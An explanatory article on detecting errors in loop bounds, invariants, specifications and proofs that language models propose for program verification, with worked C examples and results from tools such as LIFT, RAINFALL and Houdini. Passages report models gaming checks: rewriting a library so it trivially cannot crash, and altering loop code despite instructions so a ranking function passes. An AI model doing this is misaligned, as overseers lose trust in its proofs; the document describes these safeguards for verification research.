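# Detecting wrong loop bounds, specifications and proofs written by language models when nothing certifies them

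## What language models contribute to verification, and what no tool can certify

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated requirement on every possible input, not only on those someone tested. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Frama-C does this for C, Verus for Rust, and Dafny for its own programming language. Model checkers, which systematically work through a program's possible runs, are also verification tools.

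Besides the code, verifiers usually need formal statements of what a function should achieve, what it may assume, and what stays true while a loop runs. Specialists used to write these by hand, which made verification very labor-intensive. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Language models have reduced this labor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

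Loop bounds, specifications and finished proofs are formal artifacts, and a language model can get any of them wrong. A correctness oracle, such as a trusted reference answer, would settle for certain whether an artifact is right, but most new code doesn't have one. The artifact then has to be checked some other way, and how much that check is worth depends heavily on the kind of artifact.

### One function and its artifacts

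One example is a C function that returns the highest of n temperature readings. Its annotations begin with `/*@` or `//@`, which C compilers skip but Frama-C reads.

```c
/*@ requires n >= 1;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= \result;
    ensures  \exists integer k; 0 <= k < n && a[k] == \result;
*/
int highest(const int *a, int n)
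{
    int m = a[0];
    int i = 1;
    /*@ loop invariant 1 <= i <= n;
        loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m;
        loop invariant \exists integer k; 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m;
        loop assigns   i, m;
        loop variant   n - i;
    */
    while (i < n) {
        if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    //@ assert i == n;
    return m;
}
```

The `requires` lines form the precondition, which states what must be true when the function is called. There must be at least one reading, and the program must be allowed to read the memory that holds the readings. The `ensures` lines form the postcondition, which states that no reading is higher than the result and that the result is one of the readings. Without the last `ensures` line, a function that always returned the largest integer C can store would satisfy the postcondition. The `assigns` lines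 list what the code may change. The precondition and postcondition together make up the function's specification, or contract.

A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every iteration. Here it means that m is the highest of the first i readings. The expression after `loop variant`, n − i, is a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every iteration and cannot fall forever. It falls by one each time and never drops below zero, so the loop must end.

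A loop bound is an upper limit on the number of iterations. For `highest` it is n − 1, but many tools need a plain number. If the device has eight sensors, the bound is 7, and a model might write `#pragma loop_bound(0, 7)` above the loop. The timing analyser in *LLTA* (2026) uses this notation. It computes an upper limit on a program's running time and relies on such annotations wherever the compiler's analysis finds no iteration count.

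The number eight, which appears nowhere in the code, is an environment assumption, meaning a claim about callers, libraries, hardware or inputs that the analysis takes as given. Such assumptions are often written into a harness, a small program that sets up inputs and surroundings so that a tool can analyse one piece of code on its own. A harness for `highest` could contain the line `n = Frama_C_interval(1, 8);`, which makes Frama-C consider every value of n from 1 to 8 and no others. Environment assumptions can also appear in a stub, a simplified stand-in for a function whose real body the tool does not analyse, such as a fake sensor driver.

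That leaves `assert i == n`, which is a proof hint. It states a fact for the solver, the program that searches for the proof, without adding to the requirement. Solvers need surprisingly many such hints. According to *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025), before Dafny can prove that a set A is smaller than a set B that contains it, someone must state that A has no elements outside B. Dafny must prove the hint before using it for anything else.

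### A model proposes, a tool checks

Frama-C's WP plug-in turns these annotations into mathematical conditions by working backwards from what should hold at the end of the function (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026, *WP Plug-in Manual*). If x > 0 must hold after the statement x = x + 1, then x + 1 > 0 must hold before it. The plug-in repeats this step for each statement until it reaches the start of the function, where the precondition must imply the resulting condition.

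Loops get in the way, because the number of iterations to step back through varies from run to run. The verifier therefore relies on the invariant. Write P for what holds before the loop, B for the loop condition, S for the loop body, Q for what must hold afterwards and I for the invariant. Three conditions then guarantee Q whenever the loop ends:

- P ⇒ I
- {I ∧ B} S {I}
- I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q

The middle line is a Hoare triple, which means that if I and B hold before the body runs, I holds after it. In `highest`, i = 1 and m = a[0] at the start, so m is the highest of the first i readings. Each iteration compares the next reading with m and keeps the larger, which preserves the invariant. When the loop stops, i < n is false. Since 1 ≤ i ≤ n, i must equal n, so m is the highest of all n readings.

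WP generates two proof obligations for each invariant (it holds at the start, and the body preserves it), two for an integer ranking function, and one for each line of the postcondition. For a precondition, it generates one at every call, so WP checks the precondition in the callers, not in the function that relies on it.

None of these formulas depends on who wrote the invariant, which makes propose-and-check attractive. In this approach, a model suggests an artifact and a tool accepts or rejects it. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) concludes in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof and force another attempt. A proof checker is a small program that follows a finished proof, called a certificate, step by step without searching for anything.

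The argument works only if the check is sound. A sound check never accepts an artifact that lacks the property being checked (a false acceptance), but it may reject one that has the property (a false rejection). Soundness alone doesn't make a check useful, since a check that rejects everything is sound. Soundness depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the result to be valid, such as the verifier's own code and its description of how C behaves. A check is also sound only for a particular property. WP can establish that an invariant is true of the loop, but that doesn't show that the postcondition was worth proving.

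### Accepted, refuted, undecided

A check can prove a property, refute it or be inconclusive. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system in which language models propose loop invariants, treats the verifier as a function that takes a program, a set A of assumptions and a property p, and returns T, F or U for these three outcomes respectively. Soundness requires that if the verifier returns T, every run that satisfies A also satisfies p, and that if it returns F, some run satisfies A but violates p. It requires nothing if the verifier returns U. Frade's *Deductive Program Verification with Frama-C* gives Frama-C's labels for the same outcomes as True, False and Maybe.

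In `highest`, a verifier can accept 1 ≤ i ≤ n. A model might easily write 1 ≤ i < n instead, which a reader can refute in a single reading because it is false when n = 1 and i = 1, before the loop has started. But when a verifier only fails to find a proof, it has not shown that the statement is false.

An undecided check, such as a timeout, is weak evidence about whether the artifact is correct. Wei and colleagues analysed by hand the invariants from 50 randomly chosen cases in which the verifier had run out of time. Only 7 were wrong. In 19 the model had just repeated the assertion it was supposed to help prove, and in 4 more it had nearly done so. Another 9 were trivial, 5 were strong but still timed out, and the remaining 6 were correct, but the assertion in the original program was false. One of the trivial invariants was that two counters are equal. Both start at zero and grow by one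 in each iteration, yet the solver could not prove them equal in the time allowed. These 50 cases come from one benchmark, so they do not give an error rate for other tools.

Papers on quite different tools report similar failures. *ProofWright* (2025), on programs for graphics processors, describes correct code with reasonable annotations that failed to verify until the researchers cut down the solver's context by hand. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) contains two preconditions with the same meaning, but Dafny succeeds with only one of them. *Kani* (2026), on a model checker for Rust, uses Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors as its running example. The algorithm's loop runs at most 93 times, so a limit of 94 is sound, but writing out that many copies of the loop body produces a formula too large for practical solvers.

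A proof can also stall when every artifact in it is true. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, gave ChatGPT-4o a loop with a counter j that runs from 1 to m. The model's invariants were all correct, but the final assertion did not follow from them because they omitted the upper limit j ≤ m + 1. The same would happen in `highest` if a model left out i ≤ n. When a check is undecided, a system needs a cautious fallback result for the unvalidated artifact, but it has no good grounds for calling the artifact wrong.

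Better engineering will make undecided checks rarer but cannot eliminate them, because no tool can decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. If such a tool existed, someone could write a program that runs the tool on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops forever". Either answer would be wrong. The result extends to every non-trivial property of what programs do, and finding loop invariants is also undecidable in general.

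For example, a program that searches for an odd perfect number, an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, stops if and only if one exists. A general termination checker would therefore have to settle that question in number theory. Real computers have finite memory, which makes an exhaustive search possible in principle, but a single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states. A sound tool for programs in general must therefore sometimes return no answer, though it can still handle `highest` and many other useful programs.

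### Questions that no checker settles alone

All the questions so far compare one formal text with another. A model checker can settle whether the bound 7 holds for the loop when n is at most 8, for instance with an unwinding assertion, which tests that no run goes past the limit. A proof checker can settle whether a proof establishes a given statement. These are mathematical questions, so when a sound check gives a definite answer, that answer doesn't depend on the reliability of the language model that wrote the bound or proof.

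Suppose that a broken sensor reports 9999, and that the people who ordered `highest` wanted the highest reading from the sensors that work. The function meets its specification and the proof is valid, but the device reports a temperature of 9999 degrees. Or suppose the next version of the device has twelve sensors. The bound of 7 is still a correct theorem about runs with n ≤ 8, but the loop now runs 11 times. Detecting either error requires comparing a formal text with what people wanted or what the hardware is like, and a checker works only with the formal text.

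Verifying more of the program can reduce what has to be assumed. If the code that calls `highest` is available, a verifier can check that it never passes more than eight readings, which turns part of the assumption into a mathematical question. But the caller has assumptions of its own, and the chain eventually ends in a claim about people or hardware. For example, the timing analyser in *LLTA* relies on measured execution times for each machine instruction, and an error in those times affects every result without warning.

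Anthropic's 123 libraries raise the same problem. The project took its specifications from fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers had already written to feed a library random input, and Claude proved that each harness never crashes. Lim and colleagues built a small library to show what such a proof can miss. Its harness opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it, which is safe for every input up to 64 megabytes. But the read function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount still unread, so a client that twice asks for 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end. The proof is correct, but ordinary clients can still trigger this memory error. Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it.

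A harness written by a model can contain the same mistake as a reused one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, discuss an Android driver for which a model could plausibly write a harness that limits a value to between 0 and 16, its range in normal use, although an attacker can send negative numbers. An analyser would then correctly find no error in the harness, but the driver would still have one. Li, Zhou and colleagues point out that this differs from ordinary propose-and-verify because the model's proposal is itself the program under analysis.

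Mitchell and Wang (2026) explain in *Agentic Interpretation* that propose-and-check works because a tool can formally validate what the model contributes. But whether an external parser is safe, or whether a newly published vulnerability affects the installed version, depends on documentation and security advisories that are not in the code. A model can collect and weigh such evidence to reach a judgment, but it cannot certify the answer.

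### Where each artifact can go wrong

An artifact can be too permissive, accepting behaviour it should exclude, or too strict, excluding behaviour it should accept. Usually only one of these errors can make a verifier approve a faulty program.

| Artifact | What a tool can check it against | Dangerous error | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop bound | The loop, for the stated inputs | Too low: longer runs drop out of the analysis | The input limits behind the number |
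| Loop invariant | The loop: start and preservation | False, in a tool that assumes it without proof | Whether the property it helps to prove is the right one |
| Proof hint | The code and the facts already proved | False, in a tool that assumes it without proof | As for invariants |
| Precondition | Every call in the analysed code | Too strict: inputs that really occur drop out | Callers outside the analysis |
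| Postcondition | The function body | Too permissive: wrong results pass | Whether it covers everything people wanted |
| Environment assumption | Calling code, where available | Too strict: real situations drop out | Hardware, outside libraries, users and attackers |
| Proof | The exact statement it claims to prove | A gap that a faulty checker lets through | Whether the statement is the right one |

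Errors that make a proof harder mostly waste effort, and somebody notices them. A loop bound that is too high slows the analysis or makes the time estimate pessimistic, and a postcondition that is too strict leaves a correct function without a proof. The dangerous errors go unnoticed because they make the proof easier, leaving fewer runs to cover or less to show about each. The extreme case is a vacuous proof, which passes because it required nothing of substance or because its assumptions contradict each other. Rewarding a model for finished proofs can therefore push it towards these errors. Lim and colleagues describe how Anthropic's project guarded against one version of this, in which the model rewrites a library so that it trivially cannot crash. The project penalised changes to the library, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logged every change for audit.

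## Loop bounds: how a proposed limit is tested or proved

The loop below doubles a counter until it reaches n. Suppose n is always between 1 and 1000, and a language model has to supply the loop bound.

```c
int c = 1;
while (c < n) {
    c = c * 2;
}
```

After k iterations, c equals 2^k. With n = 1000, the loop is still running after nine iterations, when c is 512, and the tenth iteration takes c to 1024 and ends the loop. No smaller n needs more iterations, so the exact bound is 10. A model could easily propose 9, because 2^9 is the last power of two below 1000. It could also propose 1000, based only on the fact that c grows by at least one per iteration. That bound is valid but a hundred times the exact one.

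Suppose each iteration takes 50 processor cycles. Ignoring the final test of the loop condition, the proposals give these estimates of the worst-case running time:

| Proposed bound | Estimate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 450 cycles | A deadline of 475 cycles looks safe, but the program can miss it |
| 10 | 500 cycles | The estimate is exact |
| 1000 | 50,000 cycles | A program that easily meets a deadline of 1,000 cycles appears to miss it |

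If the loop sits inside another loop that runs 100 times, the shortfall of 50 cycles grows to 5,000.

The timing analyser *LLTA* uses such a number directly wherever the compiler finds no iteration count. It sets up an optimisation problem with a variable that counts how often the program takes each jump between blocks of instructions. The loop bounds cap some of these counts, and a solver looks for the combination that takes the most cycles. With `#pragma loop_bound(0, 9)` above the doubling loop, no combination contains a tenth iteration, so the estimate is 450 cycles. LLTA warns about a loop with no bound, but it does not check the number in an annotation.

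### Counting iterations

The simplest check adds a counter k to the program and asserts that it stays within the proposed bound.

```c
int c = 1, k = 0;
while (c < n) {
    k = k + 1;
    assert(k <= 9);
    c = c * 2;
}
```

With n = 1000, the assertion fails in the tenth iteration, so the bound of 9 is wrong. The assertion passes for every n up to 512. Test runs can therefore refute a bound, but they can prove one only if they cover every input. Testing every input is easy when n has 1000 possible values, but two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 combinations, which is too many to test.

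In *CrossCheck II*, Dall'Olio (2026) used counters of this kind to test bounds from TACLeBench, a collection of C programs for timing-analysis research, in which every loop is annotated with its maximum number of iterations. Dall'Olio ran 29 of the programs on their built-in inputs and reached 208 loops. The annotation equalled the highest observed count for 198 loops, exceeded it for 8, and was one too low for 2. Both of those 2 were `while (1)` loops that the program leaves from the middle, and their annotations seem to count only the iterations that return to the top. In the same experiment, the loop-bound analyser oRange made a similar mistake, reporting at most one iteration for a loop that runs twice.

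A verifier can also try to prove the assertion for all values of n. To prove the bound of 10, it needs a loop invariant that links the two counters, such as c = 2^k. Without such an invariant, it may fail to confirm the bound even though the bound is correct.

### Unrolling the loop

A model checker can cover all values of n at once by unrolling the loop, which means replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. For the proposed bound of 9, the result is:

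```c
if (c < n) c = c * 2;    /* copy 1 */
if (c < n) c = c * 2;    /* copy 2 */
/* ... copies 3 to 9 ... */
assert(!(c < n));        /* unwinding assertion */
```

The last line is the unwinding assertion, which states that the loop has finished by this point. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula E ∧ ¬P for the next step. E describes every run that the loop limits and the harness allow, and P is the property to check. A solver searches for values that make the formula true, and any values it finds describe a run that violates the property.

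Here the solver can find n = 1000 and c = 512, which refutes the bound. With ten copies of the loop body, no such values exist, so the bound of 10 holds for every n from 1 to 1000. A limit of 1000 would also pass, but the formula would contain 1000 copies.

Tools count loop iterations differently. Kani's limit must be one higher than the number of iterations, so the doubling loop would need 11. Setting it to the loop's correct bound of 10 would be too low, but the unwinding assertion would then fail and reveal the mistake.

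Replacing the assertion with `assume(!(c < n))` removes that protection. The solver then ignores every run in which the loop has not finished after nine iterations, which excludes n from 513 to 1000, almost half of the possible inputs. Suppose the loop also stores each value of c in an array with room for nine. The tenth iteration writes past the end of the array, but the analysis does not include that iteration, so the tool finds no error and its output looks the same as for a correct program. If n were always 1000, the assumption would rule out every run, and the tool would accept any claim about the code after the loop.

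Switching the assertion off loses the same runs if the tool drops every run that goes past the limit. A tool could instead let these runs continue after the loop with c = 512 and n = 1000, values that the real program never has together at that point. It could then raise false alarms about later code, and it would still miss the tenth write.

Experienced people also set limits too low. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) put 89 known memory errors back into four operating systems for embedded devices. They wrote 73 unit proofs, each combining a harness with loop limits to check one small part of a program. They started every loop limit at 1 and raised it only when the tool reported lines of code that no run had reached. The unit proofs found 66 of the errors (74%), and less restrictive settings exposed another 8 (9%). Of those eight, four needed higher loop limits,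 one needed a longer maximum string length, and three needed code from another source file.

Line coverage was a poor guide to whether the limits were high enough. Four of the five errors that needed a higher loop or string limit came from copying strings into fixed-size buffers. A short string can reach every line of such a loop, but only a long one overflows the buffer. Similarly, n = 2 reaches every line of the doubling loop in a single iteration. If raising a loop limit exposes an error, the loop must have been able to run past the old limit, which is what an unwinding assertion is designed to detect.

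A small guess is often right, so guessing low can become a habit. Of the 92 loops for which Amusuo and colleagues had to choose a limit, 58 needed only 2 or 3, but the highest limit was 65. Setting every limit high doesn't solve this, because the model checker can run out of memory, as it did on ten of the errors that went undetected.

Kolyakov and colleagues found similarly low limits in a survey of 2,005 verification setups from 24 open-source C and Rust projects. Explicit loop limits appeared in 54% of the setups. Among those, the median for a setup's highest limit was two, although one setup had a limit of 1,515.

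A limit of two can be correct. All 24 projects used unwinding assertions, and only two of the 1,948 setups that ran to completion failed because of them. So the limits were mostly high enough for the inputs the harnesses allowed, but a low limit can pass simply because the harness allows only short inputs. These numbers mostly describe human choices, since Kolyakov and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in only 5.2% of the setups, and Amusuo and colleagues developed their own.

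### Ranking functions

Unrolling becomes expensive for long loops, and it cannot prove anything about a loop whose number of iterations has no fixed limit. A ranking function avoids both problems because a single argument covers every iteration. Dall'Olio (2026), in *CrossCheck I*, gives two conditions for such a function V. They apply to every state s in which the loop continues, where s′ is the state one iteration later and Δ is a fixed positive number:

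- V(s′) ≤ V(s) − Δ
- V(s) > 0

If V is positive at the start, the loop then runs at most V(s₀)/Δ times, rounded up, where s₀ is the starting state.

For the doubling loop, an obvious choice is V = n − c. V is positive whenever c < n, and each iteration lowers it by c, which is at least 1. Its highest starting value is 1000 − 1 = 999, so the loop runs at most 999 times. This proves the proposed bound of 1000 but doesn't settle whether 9 or 10 is valid. The argument relies on the invariant that c is never below 1. If c were zero, doubling it would change nothing and the loop would run forever.

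Dall'Olio also proves a rule for quantities that shrink by a constant factor. Suppose V is a whole number, at least 1 while the loop continues, and each iteration at least halves it. The loop then runs at most ⌊log₂ V(s₀)⌋ + 1 times. For the doubling loop, V can be 999/c rounded down. Its values at the start of successive iterations are 999, 499, 249, 124, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, and the rule gives a bound of exactly 10.

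A proposed bound B gives a candidate ranking function, B − k, where k is the number of completed iterations. B − k falls by one with each iteration, so B is valid exactly when B − k stays positive for as long as the loop continues. With B = 9 and n = 1000, B − k reaches zero when c is 512, but the loop has one more iteration to run, so the bound is too low.

The LIFT system, described in *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* (ICML 2026), uses a language model to propose upper bounds of this kind. Any number that is high enough will do, so the task leaves more room for error than writing a complete termination proof. A formal checker tests each suggestion, and LIFT reports termination only if the check succeeds. When a bound is too low or too hard to check, LIFT analyses the failure and gives the model specific feedback for its next attempt. It proved termination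 for 152 of 171 benchmark programs.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, ask the model for the ranking function instead. In their system, RAINFALL, the model fills four gaps in a C program with variables that track the ranking function and assertions that state its conditions. UAutomizer, an established verifier, then tries to prove the assertions. With up to six queries to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash per program, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs. PROTON, which won the termination category of a 2026 verification competition, proved termination for 311.

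Proving the model's assertions is not enough, and Li, Hu and colleagues use a small loop to explain why. It runs while x > 0, and each iteration subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If y starts out negative, x grows at first, but y eventually becomes positive and x then falls. A suitable ranking function has two phases, in which −y falls until it is negative and x falls from then on. RAINFALL runs three checks, each of which catches a different mistake that a model could make here:

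- *The program is unchanged.* A model might replace x = x − y with x = x − 1, which makes x alone a valid ranking function for the altered program. RAINFALL removes the model's additions and compares the structure of the remaining code with the original.
- *The assertions are complete.* A model might forget to assert that x falls in the second phase. Everything it did assert is true, but the same assertions would also hold in a loop where x grows forever. RAINFALL compares the assertions with a fixed pattern for each type of ranking function.
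- *The assertions are true.* A model might use x − 2 in place of x. UAutomizer found a counterexample that starts with x = 1 and y = 1, where both parts of the ranking function are already negative although the loop still has an iteration to run.

Only the last check needs a verifier. The other two ensure that the verifier is checking the right problem. In the doubling loop, for example, a model that changed `c * 2` to `c * 4` could get a bound of 5 accepted. The prompt told the model not to change the original code, but it sometimes did. On 170 of the programs, the checks reported 5 false assertions and 19 errors that would have given the verifier the wrong problem (3 changed programs and 16 incomplete answers).

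RAINFALL proved 302 of the 358 programs after one query, leaving 56 (16%) unproved. Li, Hu and colleagues also reran LIFT with the same DeepSeek model on 170 programs. LIFT proved 121 after one query, leaving 49 (29%) unproved, and 140 after six.

A correct answer that the verifier cannot confirm in time also counts as a failure, so these percentages are not error rates. RAINFALL never proved 9 of the 170 programs, but UAutomizer confirmed the model's ranking function for three of them when given ten minutes instead of one.

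The choice of model affects how many proofs succeed. On the same 170 programs, RAINFALL proved 163 with GPT-5.5 and 138 with Qwen-Plus. PROTON's small fine-tuned model solved only 15 of the 358 programs on its own. Every answer has to pass the same checks, so using a weaker model reduces the number of proofs but does not make an accepted proof less reliable.

Li, Hu and colleagues leave integer overflow to a separate analysis, so an accepted proof can still fail to describe the real program. Suppose n in the doubling loop could be as large as a signed 32-bit integer allows. The counter c would reach 2^30, and the next doubling would overflow. C leaves the result undefined, but on a machine where integers wrap around, c becomes −2^31 and then 0, and the loop never ends. A termination proof that assumes unbounded integers would miss this. It cannot happen when n is at most 1000.

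### Certificates checked by integer arithmetic

A ranking-function proof normally depends on the solver or verifier that found it. A certificate removes that dependence by recording why each condition holds, in a form a small program can check by multiplying, adding and comparing whole numbers.

For the doubling loop, one of the claims is that n − c is at most 999 when the loop starts. Another way to write this is 999 − n + c ≥ 0. The known facts are 1000 − n ≥ 0 and c − 1 ≥ 0. The certificate assigns each fact a multiplier that is not negative, in this case 1 and 1, and the checker confirms that

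1 · (1000 − n) + 1 · (c − 1) = 999 − n + c.

A sum of nonnegative quantities cannot be negative, so the claim is true. The coefficients in the sum are called Farkas multipliers. If the certificate claimed 998 instead, the sum would exceed the right-hand side by 1, and the checker would reject it. The ranking conditions are checked the same way. An iteration lowers n − c by c, so the first condition follows from c − 1 ≥ 0, and the second is the loop condition c < n.

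Finding the multipliers usually takes a solver, but checking them does not, so a bug in the solver cannot get a false bound accepted. Dall'Olio used Lean 4, a system for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that if the checker accepts a certificate, the stated bound holds for every run of the program that the certificate describes.

*CrossCheck II* describes a plugin for the C and C++ compiler Clang that produces such certificates without a language model. On the 29 TACLeBench programs, it bounded 142 of 220 loops for the inputs that each program passes to its own functions, and 131 of these bounds equalled the annotated ones. It also derived cost bounds for 165 functions, and the checker accepted certificates for 161 of them. None of the loop bounds was lower than a count that Dall'Olio observed in a test run, but not all of them were exact. One program contains a doubling loop that runs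 exactly 10 times, and the plugin gave it a bound of 11.

Dall'Olio also tested the checker program, part of which lies outside the Lean proof, by changing one number at a time in 15 accepted certificates. The checker rejected 1,983 of the 2,029 altered versions, and the other 46 held in every test run. Some of those 46 merely raised a bound.

Even when the checker accepts a certificate, the user must still trust the plugin's translation, because the certificate describes a simplified version of the original program. Dall'Olio found an error in this translation while reading the plugin's source. C initialises a static local variable only once and keeps its value between calls, but the plugin treated such variables as if every call reset them. It therefore gave a fixed bound to a loop that depended on a growing static counter. The checker accepted the certificate, which was correct for the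 translated program but not for the real one. RAINFALL's first check guards against the same kind of error when a language model, rather than a plugin, changes the program.

The plugin has an optional safeguard against such errors. A separate part translates the function again, without using the first translation, and the checker compares the two versions. Of the 161 certificates, 152 passed this comparison. Users must still trust the second translation, which is shorter and simpler, and several assumptions about the running program. For example, signed integers must not overflow, and no interrupt may change the variables while the function runs. If a function calls library code that the plugin has not analysed, the stated cost of that code must also be trusted.

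A timing tool still needs a number for each of the 78 loops without a bound. Often the missing information is outside the function. When Dall'Olio looked for bounds that hold for every possible call, 87 loops had none, and in 55 of these the plugin had no range for a variable in the loop condition. Dall'Olio then ran a script that inserted 84 of the collection's annotated bounds as trusted values, including the two that were one too low. This raised the number of programs with an overall cost bound from 10 to 23 of the 29, but the plugin issues no certificate for a function whose bound depends on an annotation.

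An engineer might be most tempted to ask a language model for a bound on loops like these. LIFT and RAINFALL score only whether a program provably terminates, so they do not measure how well that would work. For proving termination, a bound of 1000 on the doubling loop is as good as a bound of 10.

Assumptions about inputs can greatly change how many functions a tool bounds. In a signal-processing library with 786 functions, the plugin bounded 161 when it analysed each file alone. It bounded 616 after Dall'Olio supplied related files and the costs of two standard functions, and assumed that every integer input without a declared range was between 1 and 1024. Bounds can also depend on the hardware. In software from a satellite instrument, two loops run once for each byte of a data structure. The structure had 120 bytes on the computer for which Dall'Olio analysed the code but 124 in the version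 that the annotations described, so a bound of 120 iterations was correct for the first but four too low for the second.

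## Loop invariants and proof hints: why most wrong guesses do no harm

A loop bound that is too low can make an analysis skip runs without warning. A wrong loop invariant is usually less dangerous, because a verifier normally has to prove the invariant before relying on it. The loop below adds 2 to s and 1 to i until i reaches n. The goal is to prove that s then equals 2n.

```c
/* n >= 0 */
int i = 0, s = 0;
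while (i < n) {
    s = s + 2;
    i = i + 1;
}
/* goal: s == 2*n */
```

Write I(i, s) for a candidate invariant, and ignore integer overflow. The three general conditions on an invariant then become:

- Start: n ≥ 0 ⇒ I(0, 0)
- Preservation: I(i, s) ∧ i < n ⇒ I(i + 1, s + 2)
- Goal: I(i, s) ∧ i ≥ n ⇒ s = 2n

Here is how five candidates do:

| Candidate | True at the start? | Preserved? | Enough for the goal? |
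|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2(i + 1) | No | Yes | No |
| s ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| s ≠ 5 | Yes | No | No |
| s = 2i | Yes | Yes | No |
| s = 2i and i ≤ n | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first candidate is false because it describes the state between the two assignments in the loop body, when s has increased but i has not. Each iteration preserves it, so only the start condition catches the mistake.

The second candidate, s ≥ 0, is true but too weak. It would also be true if the loop added 3 each time, so it cannot show that s ends up at 2n.

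The third candidate, s ≠ 5, is true because s is always even, but it fails the preservation condition. That condition covers every pair of values that satisfies the candidate and i < n, including pairs with s = 3, and adding 2 to 3 gives 5. The real program never reaches s = 3, but the candidate doesn't exclude that value. The verifier can't skip unreachable values, because working out which values are reachable is the problem the invariant is supposed to solve. An invariant that meets the first two conditions is called inductive, so s ≠ 5 is not inductive.

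The fourth candidate, s = 2i, lacks only the limit i ≤ n. As in `highest`, that limit forces i = n when the loop stops, so s = 2i gives s = 2n.

Language models sometimes propose statements that are true but not inductive. In the loop for which ChatGPT-4o left out an upper limit on j, a variable a rises or falls by one in each of m iterations, and the goal is to prove −m ≤ a ≤ m. When Li, Yan and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced one of them with the goal itself. The goal is true throughout the loop, but it isn't inductive because it allows a = m before an iteration that raises a to m + 1. For another program, GPT-4.1 proposed that either j = 2k + 2 or k = 0, which was also true but couldn't be proved without a link to a third variable, `flag`. After feedback, the model weakened or deleted the statement instead of adding the link.

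### Houdini: keeping the candidates that support each other

A model that answers the same question several times may give the right pieces in different answers, mixed with wrong ones. A procedure called Houdini, which dates from 2001, can sort them. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, adapted it as follows:

1. Collect the candidates from all the answers in one set.
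2. Check that each candidate is true at the start, and that an iteration preserves it if every candidate in the set holds beforehand.
3. Discard the candidates that fail, and repeat step 2 until none fails.
4. Check whether the remaining candidates prove the goal.

Suppose the set for the loop above is s = 2i, i ≤ n, s ≠ 5, s = 2(i + 1), i < 10 and s ≤ 20. A model might guess the last two from a few short runs.

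| Round | Discarded | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s = 2(i + 1) | It is false at the start |
| 2 | i < 10 | An iteration can take i from 9 to 10 |
| 3 | s ≤ 20 | Without i < 10, an iteration can take s from 20 to 22 |
| 4 | None | The remaining three pass together and prove the goal |

With s = 2i in the set, s must be even before each iteration. This rules out s = 3, so the true fact s ≠ 5 now survives.

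The surviving candidates can help to prove each other without circular reasoning. All of them are true at the start, and if all of them are true before an iteration, all of them are true after it. By induction, they remain true after every iteration.

In the first round, s = 2i and s = 2(i + 1) contradict each other, so assuming both makes every preservation check pass vacuously. This does no lasting harm, because the start condition removes the false candidate and the second round repeats the other checks without it. The final set is always consistent, because the program's state at the start of the loop satisfies every candidate in it.

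Given six candidates, Houdini checks at most six of the 63 non-empty subsets, because each failed round removes at least one candidate. It never discards a member of a working subset if the verifier can find the necessary proofs. If the verifier times out on a good candidate, Houdini may miss a solution, but any set it accepts is still inductive.

That guarantee covers only the complete final set. In round 2, s ≤ 20 passes both of its checks, although it is false whenever n exceeds 10. Frama-C can produce the same kind of partial result because, as Li, Yan and colleagues explain, it checks each condition separately and assumes that the other invariants hold, whether or not it has proved them. A system that keeps every invariant marked as proved, even when another has failed, can therefore accept a false one.

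Another way to use supporting facts is to add them one at a time. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LimICE*, build an ordered list of statements ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on. Each must be true at the start, and an iteration must preserve it when the earlier ones also hold:

ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψⱼ ∧ (one iteration) ⇒ ψⱼ′

Here ψⱼ′ is the same statement about the values after the iteration. In the example, s = 2i can come first and s ≠ 5 second. Sometimes no order works. If a loop swaps x and y, proving x ≥ 0 requires y ≥ 0, and proving y ≥ 0 requires x ≥ 0, so the two must be listed as a single statement. LimICE solved 349 of 367 benchmark problems with linear arithmetic.

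Houdini greatly improved the results of early language models. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, GPT-4 found a complete, working set of invariants for 293 of 469 small C programs when allowed 15 answers per program. Running Houdini on the same answers raised the total to 383, so for 90 programs GPT-4 had produced all the necessary invariants, but no single answer worked as written. Letting the model repair failed invariants brought the total to 398. For another 10 programs, the invariants were correct but Frama-C rejected them.

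### Prove the hint, then use it

Other proof hints are safe for the same reason as invariants if the verifier *asserts* them, because it then has to prove them. If it *assumes* a hint instead, it ignores every run in which the hint is false, as happened with the longer runs of the doubling loop.

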